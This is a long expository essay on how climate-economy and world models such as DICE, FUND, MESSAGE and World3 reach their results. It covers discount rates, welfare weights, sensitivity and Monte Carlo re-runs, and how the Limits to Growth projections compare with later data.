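Barrage and Nordhaus estimate that a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 causes $66 of damage under current policies. The estimate falls to $50 on the optimal path in their model, because each additional tonne does less damage in a cooler world. Governments use such estimates to decide whether a regulation is worth its cost.

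### What the future is worth

The discount rate changes the figure more than any other choice. For each rate, the table shows what $1 trillion of damage in 100 years is worth today and the social cost of carbon that Barrage and Nordhaus calculated.

| Discount rate | Present value of $1 trillion in 100 years | Social cost of carbon in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $370 billion | $485 |
| 1.5% | $226 billion | not given |
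| 2% | $138 billion | $176 |
| 3% | $52 billion | $87 |
| 4% | $20 billion | $49 |
| 5% | $7.6 billion | $32 |

Economists usually derive the rate from the Ramsey rule, named after Frank Ramsey:

r = ρ + ηg

The discount rate, r, has two parts. The first, ρ (rho), is the pure rate of time preference, which reduces the value of well-being only because it comes later. At 1.5 per cent a year, a person's well-being a century from now counts for 23 per cent as much as the same well-being today. At 0.1 per cent, it counts for 90 per cent.

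The second part accounts for people getting richer. The yearly growth of consumption per person is g, and η (eta) sets how quickly an extra dollar loses value as a person's consumption rises. A dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich if η is 1, and a quarter as much if η is 2. If warming made people poorer over time, g would be negative, making this part negative too, and harm to them would count for more.

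Nicholas Stern, who led a review of climate economics for the British government, set ρ at 0.1 per cent and η at 1. In 2008 Nordhaus set them at 1.5 per cent and 2. If consumption grows by 2 per cent a year, Stern's values give a discount rate of 2.1 per cent and Nordhaus's give 5.5 per cent. Stern expected slower growth, so his rate was about 1.4 per cent. Pindyck reports that Stern's analysis implied a social cost of carbon above $200, while Nordhaus's implied $20 or less. He attributes much of the gap to the discount rate, though they also disagreed about damage and the cost of cutting emissions.

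Stern argued on ethical grounds that someone's welfare should not count less because they are born later. Critics reply that a near-zero ρ would also require people today to save far more than they do, for the benefit of descendants who will probably be richer. A version of this problem appears in DICE, where people save and invest so much at low discount rates that output grows and emissions are higher in the early years.

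Nordhaus preferred to set the discount rate to match the returns that people accept in markets. If money earns 5 per cent elsewhere, a climate project that earns 2 per cent leaves future people poorer than they could have been. This argument is good if somebody invests the money and passes on the proceeds, but much weaker if people today spend it. People saving for their own retirement also reveal little about what they think they owe strangers born in 2120.

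DICE's main purpose is to calculate an optimal policy for people. In their 2023 paper, Barrage and Nordhaus nevertheless compare their approach to that of a marine biologist, who makes no moral judgement about what whales eat. The comparison is weak because marine biologists don't calculate an optimal diet for whales. Barrage and Nordhaus also call ρ and η "normative parameters", and they lower ρ from 1.5 to 1 per cent because market interest rates had fallen, which changes how much the well-being of unborn people counts in the model.

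Market interest rates can't determine both parameters. With 2 per cent growth, a ρ of 1 per cent and an η of 1.5 give a discount rate of 4 per cent, but so do a ρ of 0 and an η of 2. Interest rates alone therefore can't show whether people are impatient or dislike inequality. If growth fell to 0.5 per cent, the first pair would give a discount rate of 1.75 per cent and the second 1 per cent.

The published version of DICE-2023 adds 2.5 percentage points for risk to a safe rate of 2 per cent, because Barrage and Nordhaus assume that climate investments share half of the economy's general risk. They concede that the evidence for this is thin. Metcalf and Stock argue for the opposite adjustment because cutting emissions pays off most if the future turns out badly, so it works like insurance, and people accept low returns on insurance. The disagreement is partly factual, since the addition makes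 sense if damage is worst when economies are booming and emitting heavily, but not if the worst damage comes with economic collapse.

*Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (Cai 2025) reports a survey of experts in which the median discount rate was 2 per cent, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points. In DICE, raising the discount rate from 2 to 4 per cent cuts the social cost of carbon by nearly three-quarters.

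### Whose losses count

Models that divide the world into regions raise the same question about people alive today. Suppose the average person consumes $50,000 a year in a rich region and $2,000 in a poor one. If η is 1, an extra dollar does 25 times as much good in the poor region. A model that maximises total well-being would therefore transfer income from rich to poor until everyone had the same.

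Many modellers prevent this with Negishi weights, named after the economist Takashi Negishi. They multiply each region's well-being by a number that makes a dollar count the same everywhere. In the example, each person in the rich region receives 25 times the weight of a person in the poor one. If η were 1.5, as in the 2023 working paper on DICE, the ratio would be 125. Stanton (2010) objects in *Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models* that these weights freeze the current distribution of income between regions, and that most people who use the models have never heard of them.

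DICE has only one region, so it needs no such weights. It hides inequality in another way, by adding up losses and gains wherever they fall. RICE, its regional version, can use Negishi weights, and *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World (2025)* examines how they affect the carbon prices RICE produces. The paper describes discounting as a similar weighting, by date instead of place, and calls it surprising that economists have studied regional weights so much less.

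The two practices are hard to reconcile. Modellers discount harm to future people partly because those people will be richer and need the money less. They then use Negishi weights to remove the same consideration when comparing rich and poor people alive today. As a result, a model can discount the losses of a farmer in a poor country late in the century because the world has grown richer, yet give those losses no extra weight even though the farmer is still poor.

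Supporters of the weights can answer that a climate model should find an efficient climate policy and leave redistribution to taxes and foreign aid. Otherwise, they can argue, the model would mainly recommend a vast transfer of income that no government intends to make. *Equitable Growth's Must-Read*, a commentary on Stanton's work, replies that a good policy should count everyone's well-being equally even if no such transfer will happen. This seems right for climate policy, because it determines how much harm emitters in rich countries may impose on people in poor ones. Modellers can also use equity weights, which give a poor person's dollar more value than a rich person's, as Britain did when it adopted a social cost of carbon in the early 2000s.

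The problem is starkest when economists value deaths. They usually do this by asking what people would pay to avoid a small risk of dying. If 10,000 people would each pay $500 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying, together they would pay $5 million to prevent one expected death. Poorer people can pay less, so this method puts a lower value on deaths in poorer countries.

This is defensible when a poor country spends its own money, since its people may prefer clinics or food to very expensive safety measures. The same reasoning doesn't apply to climate change, where the people who cause the risk and the people who die from it often live in different countries. *The mortality cost of carbon* partly avoids this problem by reporting the number of deaths from additional emissions, without a price or a discount rate. Anyone who wants a social cost of carbon that includes those deaths still has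 to put a value on them.

In *What is the general Welfare?*, Manski (2025) describes how economists choose welfare functions. Society rarely tells them what it wants to maximise, so they guess, guided somewhat by what people seem to prefer and by what keeps the mathematics manageable. He worries that the resulting functions are often far from people's actual preferences.

### Why carbon removal comes late

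Process-based models have no damage function, but most still need a discount rate, which strongly affects when emissions fall. If a climate goal limits total emissions up to 2100, removing a tonne from the air late in the century counts the same as not emitting a tonne now.

Suppose preventing a tonne today costs $100, and removing a tonne in 55 years will cost $400. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, the future $400 is worth $27 today. At 3 per cent it is worth $79, and at 1.5 per cent $176. So in a model that minimises discounted cost, changing only the discount rate switches the result from later removal at 5 or 3 per cent to prevention now at 1.5 per cent.

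The carbon price follows the same arithmetic, usually rising at the discount rate along the cheapest path that stays within a fixed emissions total. At 5 per cent, a price of $50 today becomes about $730 in 55 years, enough to pay for very expensive machines. REMIND and MESSAGE normally optimise over the whole century at once, which produces this pattern directly. GCAM solves one period at a time, but modellers often give it a carbon price that rises in a similar way.

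The calculation would be sound if somebody invested $27 now at 5 per cent and spent the resulting $400 on removal that worked. Without such a fund, people in the 2080s have to pay for removal themselves. They also bear a risk that a model with fixed technology costs leaves out, which is that removal may turn out to be impractical on a large scale when it is too late to prevent the emissions. Most of these models also put no cost on warming itself, so they add nothing for the extra heat in the decades before removal begins. These problems matter for the pathways that limit warming to 1.5°C, many of which rely on removal.

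### Pindyck's case against the models

Pindyck, an economist at MIT, called cost-benefit models "close to useless as tools for policy analysis" and wrote in the abstract of his paper that they tell us "very little".

Pindyck mainly complains that modellers can choose important inputs freely. Someone who favours strict climate policy can pick a low discount rate, and someone who opposes it can pick a high one. Either can then present the result as the output of a scientific model. He quotes a colleague who said, "I can make a model tie my shoe laces." The danger is that modellers will tune their models to produce the results they want, although Pindyck shows only that they could, not that any particular modeller did.

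He also argues that the damage functions are made up. No theory requires losses to rise with the square of temperature, and nobody has observed a modern economy after 5°C of warming. The apparent support can also be circular. Nordhaus cited an IPCC statement that 4°C of warming would cost between 1 and 5 per cent of output, but the IPCC had taken those figures from a survey of several IAMs.

Pindyck was equally doubtful about climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Without feedbacks, doubling would warm the planet by about 1.2°C. Feedbacks, such as the extra water vapour in warmer air, raise this to 1.2/(1 − f), where f measures their combined strength. Warming is 3°C if f is 0.6 and 6°C if f is 0.8, so a modest error in f can double the estimate. This objection has lost some force since 2013. The estimates he used gave a 5 per cent chance of more than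 7°C, whereas the IPCC's 2021 report, which Cai cites, gives a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C.

His most serious objection is that a function fitted to mild warming contains no information about the small chance of an enormous loss, which he thinks matters most for policy. The economist Martin Weitzman made the point mathematically in 2009. If η is 2, a 1 per cent chance of losing 99 per cent of consumption reduces expected well-being about 32 times as much as a certain loss of 3 per cent. As the possible loss approaches 100 per cent, the expected reduction in well-being grows without limit unless the probability of the loss shrinks fast enough. Under a fat-tailed distribution, in which extreme outcomes stay relatively likely, it may not. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem.

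The theorem depends on the exact form of the equations, and the infinity disappears if losses have a limit. Pindyck notes that a fat tail doesn't by itself justify large spending. Metcalf and Stock still accept the practical conclusion that people should be willing to pay a lot to insure against the worst cases.

Weitzman also proposed a damage function with an extra term that grows very quickly as temperature rises. At 3°C of warming, the world loses about 3 per cent of its output, almost the same as in DICE-2023, but at 6°C it loses half, four times the DICE-2023 figure. Evidence from the warming so far fits both functions.

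Running a model thousands of times with randomly drawn inputs doesn't solve this, because somebody has to choose the probabilities, as Pindyck (2015) explains in *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy*. He had tried three plausible distributions for future warming with the same average and spread, and found that they implied very different willingness to pay to avoid that warming.

In the same paper, Pindyck compares IAMs with the *Limits to Growth* models. He thinks those models impressed people mainly because they ran on a computer, and that a simple and mistaken argument gained a "veneer of scientific legitimacy". He doesn't equate the two, since IAM builders try to follow climate science and economics, but he accuses them of overselling their results in much the same way.

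Pindyck argues that a model is hardly needed, because anyone who picks a discount rate has more or less picked a social cost of carbon. Barrage and Nordhaus agree that different models give similar figures at the same discount rate. They present this as reassuring, but it would be more so if the models didn't share so many sources. Pindyck's claim is too strong, though. When Barrage and Nordhaus used a damage function three times as steep, the social cost of carbon rose to $124, about as large a change as moving from a 4 to a 2.5 per cent discount rate.

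Despite his criticism of IAMs, Pindyck favoured cutting emissions as insurance. As an alternative to the models, he suggested asking experts for the probabilities of a few disasters, such as a 20 per cent chance that output falls by a tenth in 50 years, a 10 per cent chance that it falls by 30 per cent, and a 5 per cent chance that it falls by half. The expected loss is 7.5 per cent of output. Dividing its present value by the emission cuts needed to prevent the disasters gives a social cost of carbon. This method is much easier to follow than DICE, but its answer still depends on the disputed discount rate. Over 50 years, a rate of 1 per cent gives an answer seven times as high as a rate of 5 per cent.

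### Does disclosure help?

The best defence of integrated assessment models (IAMs) is that people can dispute and replace an explicit assumption. Metcalf and Stock compare the models with Pindyck's proposed panel of experts. Outsiders can rerun a model to see what a different assumption would do, which they can't do with a panel, and panel members might also be chosen for political balance. Metcalf and Stock also object that a panel forbidden to use IAMs would exclude useful evidence, but Pindyck had been happy for experts to consult them. Either approach is better than ignoring climate harm because it is uncertain, since that amounts to setting it at zero.

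*Some Contributions of Integrated Assessment Models of Global Climate Change* (Weyant 2017) adds that much of the uncertainty comes from gaps in the science rather than from how people build the models, and a panel would face the same gaps. In the earlier paper, Weyant argues that the models are most useful for showing which assumptions matter and which policies work well under many of them. This use is more modest than calculating an optimal carbon price and less vulnerable to the criticisms of Pindyck, who himself accepts IAMs as teaching devices.

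Critics have changed the models. Between 2016 and 2023, DICE's damage coefficient nearly doubled. Cai reports that researchers also found faults in the 2016 version's climate equations, which were replaced in the 2023 version. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* describes a more thorough replacement, the open-source model GIVE, which updates the projections of population and growth, the climate equations, the damage functions and the discounting. Its estimate of the social cost of carbon is $185 per tonne at a discount rate of 2 per cent, with a range from $44 to $413. Cai also describes a version of DICE in which five interacting tipping points raise the social cost of carbon nearly eightfold. IAMs can therefore represent catastrophes, although the probabilities of those tipping points still come largely from judgement.

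But correction can be very slow. Nordhaus published the 87 per cent assumption in 1991, in a table that any economist could read, and the IPCC chapter repeated most of it 23 years later. The Negishi weights that Stanton complained about were also in the published equations, and hardly anyone noticed them. In both cases the modellers had disclosed the assumption, but few readers had the time, the training or a reason to look for it.

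One of Metcalf and Stock's criteria for an official estimate is that non-experts should be able to understand how it was made. DICE comes closest to meeting it. A determined reader can find the 0.5 per cent judgemental adjustment, see that it makes up about a sixth of the damage at 3°C, and work out that removing it would take roughly $10 off the $66 social cost of carbon. That calculation requires knowing that the social cost of carbon rises almost in proportion to the damage coefficient. Someone who sees only the $66 in a government document can't do any of this.

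Comparing models is harder. Metcalf and Stock point out that FUND gave consistently lower damage estimates than the other two models in an American government study, which averaged the results and never explained the difference. A process-based model may contain thousands of technology costs, and a reader who wonders why so much carbon removal appears after 2070 would have to know that the discount rate could be responsible. In practice, most people can find out what an assumption contributes only if someone with the code changes it and runs the model again.

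## What happens when the models' inputs and structure are changed

Critics began re-running Forrester's World2 little more than a year after he published it. Some changed only its numbers, such as the birth rate, while others changed its structure, meaning the list of variables and the equations that connect them. Forrester and the *Limits* team had claimed that the structure mattered far more than the numbers. The re-runs mostly support this claim, but that does not help the team, because their critics disputed the structure too.

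### Adding technology to World2 and World3

An online teaching version of World2, the Cultural Evolution Society's *Model 8*, lets anyone change five of the inputs. One exercise halves the normal birth rate, from 4 births a year per 100 people to 2. Population then stays much lower and the quality of life soars, but so does pollution, which eventually causes a general collapse. The likely reason is that, in Forrester's pollution table, pollution per person triples when capital per person doubles from its 1970 level. Half as many people, each with twice as much capital, therefore produce one and a half times as much pollution in total.

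Robert Boyd instead changed the structure of World2. In a note in *Science* in August 1972, he added technology as a sixth stock, with multipliers through which it affected the other five. The altered model produced the future that technological optimists expect, with high living standards and no collapse. Boyd used this result to argue that World2 couldn't settle the dispute between optimists and pessimists, since each side could produce the future it expected by building its own beliefs into the model. He didn't offer the result as a prediction.

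The Sussex group did the same for World3, having seen a draft of the technical report. *Critical approaches to innovation and alternative policy models for innovation* (2025) describes the group's critique as the first book from the university's Science Policy Research Unit. It was published in Britain as *Thinking about the Future*, and publishers elsewhere later retitled it *Models of Doom*. The group assumed that technology for finding and saving resources and for controlling pollution would improve steadily, by something like 1 or 2 per cent a year. With that change, World3 no longer showed a collapse within the period it covers.

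Such modest rates can do this because they compound, unlike the *Limits* team's single improvement in 1975. If resource use per unit of output falls by 2 per cent a year, it takes nearly 70 years to reach a quarter of its starting level, but by 2100 it is down to about a twelfth. By the exhaustion formula, this extends the life of World3's resources from about 60 years to 90. If discoveries also add 2 per cent a year to the remaining resources, they last 250 years, well past the end of World3's run.

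Meadows and colleagues replied in a chapter of the same book. They argued that technology takes capital and time, which the Sussex runs hardly allowed for, and that the two groups' main disagreement was over humanity's place in nature. The point about capital and time is a good one. Cleaner factories cost money, and discoveries cannot add 2 per cent a year to resources for ever, because the earth's crust is finite. But the Sussex critics didn't need to show that progress would continue at these rates. The *Limits* team had claimed that even the most optimistic assumptions about technology only postponed the collapse until some date before 2100, and the Sussex runs showed that this result depended on treating technological progress as a single event.

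Other critics thought the most important missing feedback was people's reaction to worsening conditions. Marie Jahoda, a social psychologist in the Sussex group, argued that societies change course when conditions become intolerable. Oerlemans, Tellings and de Vries added a social response in their own re-run, published in *Nature*, also in August 1972, and the press treated the more hopeful result as proof of a flaw in the MIT models. Hecox objected that such critics never explained why they ignored delays in recognising a problem, which may let it become irreversible before anyone reacts. This is fair, but the original models just as conveniently left out people's reactions entirely.

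By 1976 some economists considered the matter closed. Resources' *Limits to the Growth Debate* called the study "seriously wrong" on resource data and praised the Sussex book as one of several convincing refutations. The refutations do seem convincing against the claim that collapse follows from almost any reasonable assumptions. But a re-run can't rule out collapse. Boyd's prosperous world and Forrester's ruined one both came from equations that somebody chose, and neither run shows which choice was better.

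### Three changes of 10 per cent

In 1976 P. Vermeulen and D. de Jongh published a result that was more awkward for the *Limits* team because it needed no new variables. They changed World3's parameters one at a time by a small percentage and recorded how far the main outputs moved. They then changed the parameters to which the outputs were most sensitive together. *Uncertainty analysis of the Limits to Growth model* (Heath, Stappenbelt and Ros, 2019) reports that they averted the population collapse by changing three parameters by 10 per cent each in 1975.

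The three parameters were the amount of capital needed to produce a dollar of yearly industrial output, the average lifetime of that capital, and the share of output that people consume. All three affect how fast industry grows. Suppose, with figures close to World3's, that a factory costs $3 for each dollar it produces a year and lasts 14 years. Consumers take 43 per cent of output, farming and services take 22 per cent, and industry reinvests the other 35 per cent. Capital then grows each year by

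0.35 / 3 − 1 / 14 = 4.5 per cent.

The table shows what happens when all three parameters change by 10 per cent in the direction that slows growth, and then in the direction that speeds it up.

| | Capital per dollar of output | Share reinvested | Lifetime of capital | Growth of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $3.00 | 35% | 14 years | 4.5% a year |
| Slower | $3.30 | 30.7% | 12.6 years | 1.4% a year |
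| Faster | $2.70 | 39.3% | 15.4 years | 8.1% a year |

Growth is investment minus depreciation, and both are larger than the difference between them, so small errors in each can produce a large error in the growth rate. At 4.5 per cent a year, industry grows ninefold in 50 years, and at 1.4 per cent it only doubles. The slower combination is presumably the one that averted the collapse, because it leaves far more resources in the ground.

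The result undermines *The Limits to Growth* less than it first appears to, because the changes together remove more than two-thirds of industrial growth, even though they sound tiny, and the book itself recommended holding capital constant. The result undermines World3 as a forecast much more, because nobody in 1972 knew the world's average ratio of capital to output to within 10 per cent, and it is hard to see how anyone could have. Heath and colleagues quote two other critics, Austin and Cottler, who argued in 1977 that the output of a model this sensitive is of "little practical interest".

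A uniform 10 per cent change is also a crude test, because some parameters in World3 rest on decades of statistics and others on a guess. The same percentage may be far too much for one and far too little for another. In *Analysing the validity and robustness of the iconic World 3 global model*, Jochaud Du Plessix, Fenet and Longaretti (2021) argue that this generic treatment led the early studies to some incorrect conclusions. They used modern computing power to calculate how much of the variation in the results comes from each parameter. A fairer test also needs an estimate of how wrong each parameter's value might be.

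### A million versions of World3

Monte Carlo analysis attempts this by giving each parameter a range of possible values, and a likelihood for each, instead of one fixed value. The computer randomly draws a value for every parameter, runs the model, records the output, and repeats with new draws. After many runs, the spread of the outputs shows how uncertain the result is, provided the ranges were right. The couple saving for thirty years could draw an interest rate for each run from a bell curve centred on 3 per cent, which would give them a spread of final balances instead of a single sum.

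Heath and colleagues rewrote World3 in a modern programming language and ran it a million times. They calculated each parameter's standard deviation from the data in the 1974 technical volume where there were enough. Often there were not, so they assigned a standard deviation of 15 to 20 per cent to parameters based on intuition or a single source, 10 to 15 per cent to those with two or three sources, and 5 to 10 per cent to those with more. They describe these assigned figures as "essentially arbitrary" and ask how anyone could calculate the standard deviation of a single data point.

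Table functions were harder to vary, because each is a whole curve. For each run, the program drew one random number per table and used it to shift the entire curve up or down, moving it furthest where the data were most scattered. This keeps the curve smooth but also roughly preserves its original shape, so if the *Limits* team drew an S-shaped curve where the true relationship was a straight line, few of the million runs would come close to it.

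The outputs varied widely. In some runs the population exceeded 10 billion, compared with a peak of about 7 billion in the standard run. Heath and colleagues expressed the standard deviation of each output as a fraction of its 1970 value. For population it reached 0.43, or about 1.5 billion people, which is roughly a fifth of the standard run's peak. It reached 0.54 for industrial output per person and 3.6 for pollution. Both the average and the median population stayed well below the standard run.

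Yet in more than 95 per cent of runs, the trend lines had nearly the same shape as in the standard run, with growth followed by decline. Heath and colleagues plotted the population in 100 of the runs, and it rose slowly to 2100 without falling in only two. They concluded that the exact numbers might be of little practical use but that the pattern was still of interest, as the *Limits* team had said all along.

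### Why the collapse is fragile and the trend is stable

Vermeulen and de Jongh removed the collapse with three small changes, but Heath and colleagues found it in nearly all of a million runs. Both results can be correct, because small changes chosen to push the model in one direction add up, while random changes mostly cancel out.

Suppose each of the three parameters above has a standard deviation of 10 per cent and varies independently of the others. Each then has about a 16 per cent chance of being at least 10 per cent off in the direction that slows industry. The chance that all three are is 0.16 × 0.16 × 0.16, or about 1 in 250. Other combinations could slow growth as much, but most draws will contain some changes that slow it and others that speed it up.

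These odds depend heavily on the assumed spread. With a standard deviation of 20 per cent, the chance rises to about 1 in 34, and with 5 per cent it falls to about 1 in 85,000. So figures that Heath and colleagues call arbitrary partly determine whether a world without collapse counts as a serious possibility or a remote one.

The result also depends on the assumption that the parameters are independent. Suppose statisticians overcount the world's capital by 10 per cent. Their estimate of capital per dollar of output will then be 10 per cent too high, and so will their estimate of capital's lifetime if they calculate it by dividing total capital by the amount scrapped each year. The first error makes growth look slower and the second makes it look faster, so growth in the example falls only from 4.5 to 4.1 per cent. Errors linked in this way would make the combination that averts the collapse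 even rarer. Other links could make it more common. For instance, a society that saves less might also maintain its factories less well, so they wear out sooner.

The two studies also changed parameters at different times. Vermeulen and de Jongh changed them in 1975, partway through the run, as a government or a change in habits might. Because this represents a decision to make the world work differently, the earlier study is more useful for judging whether people could avoid a collapse. Heath and colleagues drew values once and held them for the whole run, with no policies along the way, to represent ignorance about how the world works. Their later study is better for judging whether errors in the original data could have produced the collapse by accident, and its results suggest that they probably didn't.

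The trend is also stable for the simpler reason that all million versions contain a fixed stock of resources that growing industry uses up. If use grows by 4 per cent a year, a 20 per cent error in the size of the stock moves the date of exhaustion by only about five years. Resource use has to stop growing to prevent exhaustion, and random changes to constants seldom produce the continual improvement that Boyd and the Sussex group deliberately added.

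Heath and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They point out that World3 has no separate sector for renewable resources, which makes a collapse nearly certain, and that its structure could cause larger errors than its parameters do. Their 95 per cent is therefore the share of runs that agree within one structure, not the probability that the world will collapse.

### When a robust result comes from the equations

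A result can survive every test of the inputs because the equations leave it no alternative. Keyfitz (1977), in *Understanding World Models*, gives a clear example. A simulation called TEMPO found that slower population growth raised income per person in all 19 countries to which its users applied it, and they called the conclusion extremely robust. Brian Arthur and Geoffrey McNicoll traced it to the equation for output, which has the same form as the one in DICE:

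output = A × capital^0.25 × labour^0.75

If the number of workers doubles and capital stays the same, output rises by a factor of 2^0.75, or 1.68, so output per worker falls by 16 per cent. The formula gives this result for any country, so applying it to 19 countries provides no more evidence for the conclusion than applying it to one, though the conclusion may still be right.

Keyfitz, a demographer, found the same thing in the world models of the time. The world in Forrester's model collapses because he set resources low and allowed little substitution. A model from the Bariloche Foundation in Argentina assumed generous resources and found no physical barrier to universal development before 2060. Documentation didn't help much. One such model was explained in five volumes, and even a patient reader couldn't tell from them which assumptions mattered. Keyfitz recommended treating each model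 as a black box and changing its inputs to find out which of them dominate. For example, if a model assumes that pollution rises in proportion to income and becomes fatal at a certain level, those two assumptions put a ceiling on income, whatever the rest of the model contains.

Keyfitz wrote this for the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA). Seven years later, IIASA's own energy study became the best-known case of the problem. The study, *Energy in a Finite World* (1981), projected the world's energy supply to 2030, including a large expansion of nuclear power and of synthetic fuels made from coal. Bill Keepin, who had worked at the institute, and Brian Wynne concluded in *Nature* in 1984 that the scenarios appeared rigorous but were unstable and rested on informal guesswork.

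Their method was close to what Keyfitz had proposed. They compared the inputs of the supply model, an early version of MESSAGE, with its outputs, and found that simple arithmetic on the inputs reproduced much of the projected energy mix. When they made small changes to costs, well within the uncertainty of any fifty-year estimate, the mix changed drastically.

It is normal for a program that looks for the cheapest mix within set limits to both repeat its inputs and overreact to them. Suppose the world needs 100 units of energy, nuclear power costs $10 a unit and coal $10.50, and the modeller decides that neither can supply more than 80 units. The program uses 80 units of nuclear power and 20 of coal. If the price of nuclear power rises by 6 per cent, to $10.60, the program switches to 80 units of coal and 20 of nuclear power. The figure of 80 comes from the modeller's limit, and which fuel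 supplies it depends on a price difference that nobody can predict decades ahead.

Wolf Häfele, who had led the energy study, and his colleague Hans-Holger Rogner rejected the criticism, replying that nobody had meant the models to generate the scenarios on their own. The team had made judgements about demand, costs and how fast industries could build, used the models to check that these judgements were consistent, and revised them where they weren't. This is a sensible use of a model, since a plan that needs more coal than anyone can mine is useless. But in describing the models this way, Häfele and Rogner conceded much of what Keepin and Wynne had argued. If the numbers express expert judgement, readers need to know whose judgement it was and what else the experts considered, and a large computer model tends to distract them from asking.

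### Errors and updates in the climate models

Re-runs of the climate-economy models have revealed mistakes as well as debatable assumptions. In 2012, Frank Ackerman and Charles Munitz broke down the FUND model's damage estimates by sector. They found that the model's gains to farming from mild warming offset much of the harm in other sectors and were based on old research. They also found that one of the farming equations could divide by zero.

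The fault is easy to reproduce. Suppose a modeller wants a curve for the effect of warming on farming. The curve has to start at zero when there is no warming, reach its best point at some ideal temperature rise, P, and match a published estimate, E, for 3.2°C. The only parabola that does this gives, for a warming of T,

effect = E × (T² − 2PT) / (3.2² − 6.4P).

If P is 1.6, the denominator is zero. A parabola that peaks at 1.6°C returns to zero at 3.2°C, so it can't have any other value there. When P is close to 1.6, the results are absurd. At 2°C of warming, the effect is −37 times E if P is 1.59 and +38 times E if P is 1.61.

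A modeller who uses one best guess for P may never notice the fault. But in a Monte Carlo analysis that draws P from a bell curve, a few draws will land close to 1.6 and produce enormous gains or losses. Adding more runs doesn't help, because the average never converges. Richard Tol and David Anthoff, who developed FUND, disputed that the fault had distorted their published estimates. The fault came to light because outsiders could get the code, but by then the model had been in use for years and the American government had relied on it.

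The more important re-runs of DICE replaced old inputs with newer ones. The 2016 version recommended a path with 3.5°C of warming in 2100. In a 2020 paper in *Nature Climate Change*, Martin Hänsel and colleagues corrected the model's treatment of carbon and heat, used a more recent estimate of damage, and replaced Nordhaus's discounting with the views of the experts in the survey that Cai also cites. Under about three-quarters of those experts' views, the updated model's best path kept warming within 2°C, and under about a third it kept warming within 1.5°C. Nordhaus's own 2023 version also recommended a path with less warming than the 2016 version, at 2.6°C.

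The same basic model has therefore supported both the Paris Agreement's target and a much weaker one. Hänsel and colleagues had good reasons for each change, and improving a model's climate equations is ordinary scientific progress. Replacing one economist's ethical parameters with a survey of experts is a different kind of change, because experts on discounting have no special authority over what people owe to their descendants. The survey is still useful for showing how many experts hold views that lead to each target.

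Some modelling choices that look purely technical can change the recommended policy. Early versions of DICE moved forward ten years at a time. Cai reports that these long steps alone made the recommended carbon tax up to about 50 per cent higher than in a version with yearly steps. No one chose ten-year steps to raise the tax, and an official who saw only the tax would have had no reason to ask about them.

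Changing the structure of the climate models can also change their results, even when the inputs stay the same. Nordhaus calculated in 2019 that the possible loss of the Greenland ice sheet adds little to the social cost of carbon. Cai and colleagues got a similar result when they treated tipping points separately. But when they modeled five tipping points and let passing one make others more likely, the social cost of carbon rose nearly eightfold.

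Even the direction of an effect can depend on another assumption. In the version of DICE with uncertain economic growth that Cai describes, greater aversion to risk raises the social cost of carbon if people strongly prefer steady consumption over time, but lowers it if they don't mind consumption varying from year to year. The second result is surprising, because most people would expect a more cautious society to pay more to prevent emissions. Cai and colleagues also found that adding either uncertain growth or tipping points raised the cost, but that adding both did not raise it further, so testing each change separately and summing the effects would overstate the cost.

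### What a single number conceals

These experiments show why false precision is hard to avoid. Barrage and Nordhaus's figure of $66 for the social cost of carbon looks accurate to the dollar, but lowering the discount rate alone can raise it to $100 or more. Keyfitz wrote that "to stop with one value for each input" is to grossly exaggerate what anyone knows about the world.

A range is better than a single estimate, but it covers only what the modellers decided to vary. GIVE's range of $44 to $413 per tonne includes uncertainty about the climate, growth and damage, but it assumes a 2 per cent discount rate and so leaves out disagreement about that rate. It also leaves out any causes of harm missing from the model's equations. Readers may well take such a range as the limits of what could happen, which would be a more serious mistake than trusting the last digit of a single estimate.

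As Pindyck pointed out, probabilities don't solve the problem if somebody has to guess them. Heath and colleagues give the standard deviation of population to two decimal places, although they had to invent many of the parameter spreads used to calculate it. Wider spreads would have produced a larger figure. The assumption that the parameters' errors are independent matters as much. Suppose nine uncertain parameters can each move the result by 10 per cent, and their effects add up. The combined standard deviation is √9 × 10, or 30 per cent, if the errors are independent, and 90 per cent if they all move together. A million runs can estimate either figure very precisely, but they can't show which assumption is correct.

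Value judgements fit even less well into a probability distribution. Suppose a committee is evenly divided between discount rates of 1 and 4 per cent. The social cost of carbon is $485 at the lower rate and $49 at the higher one, and the average is $267, a figure nobody on the committee believes in. The members disagree about values, not about a fact that later evidence might reveal, so it would be more honest to give both figures and say which view of the future each one reflects.

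Changing a model's structure as well as its inputs gives a better idea of what is unknown, and sometimes this can be done on a pocket calculator. In 1977, Keyfitz estimated where the world's population, then 4 billion, would level off. He got 6.3 billion if growth fell steadily to zero by 2025, and 7.9 billion if it took until 2050. When he kept the 2050 date but treated rich and poor countries separately, the estimate rose to 8.6 billion, because the poor countries were growing faster and made up more and more of the total. He settled on about 8 billion. The population passed that in 2022 and is still growing by about 70 million a year, so it will probably exceed his highest estimate in the early 2030s. All three calculations assumed that growth would end by 2050 at the latest, which he could not have confirmed in 1977 by doing more calculations.

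## How old projections compare with what happened

World3's standard run shows industrial output per person falling from about 2015. The first version of DICE, published in 1992, included figures for the world economy in 2015. That year has passed, so anyone can compare both models with what happened. World3 does well in most of the published comparisons, while DICE's projections had some large errors. But a good match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the data so far come from years of growth, which nearly all of World3's scenarios share.

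### The standard run after thirty and forty years

*A comparison of The Limits to Growth with 30 years of reality* (Turner, 2008) compared data for 1970 to 2000 with three of the twelve original scenarios. The first was the standard run, and the second was a high-technology scenario with almost unlimited resources, heavy recycling and doubled crop yields. In the third, the stabilised world, people also choose small families and limit industrial growth. The standard run fitted the data best. Its projected population for 2000 was almost exactly right, and its food and industrial output per person were within 15 per cent of the data.

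In every scenario in *The Limits to Growth*, the economy is still growing in 2000. Critics often say the book predicted a collapse by that year, and Turner found this claim in textbooks, newspapers and even a United Nations report.

But World3 got the population right partly by luck. In the standard run, the birth rate for 2000 is about 15 per cent too high and the death rate about 40 per cent too high. The actual rates that year were roughly 22 births and 9 deaths per 1,000 people, so each error is 3 to 4 per 1,000, and the two nearly cancel out.

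The high-technology scenario fitted badly, projecting twice as much food per person as people actually had. But it assumes big improvements in recycling and pollution control from 1975 that nobody made, so it would have fitted badly whether or not the standard run is right about the future.

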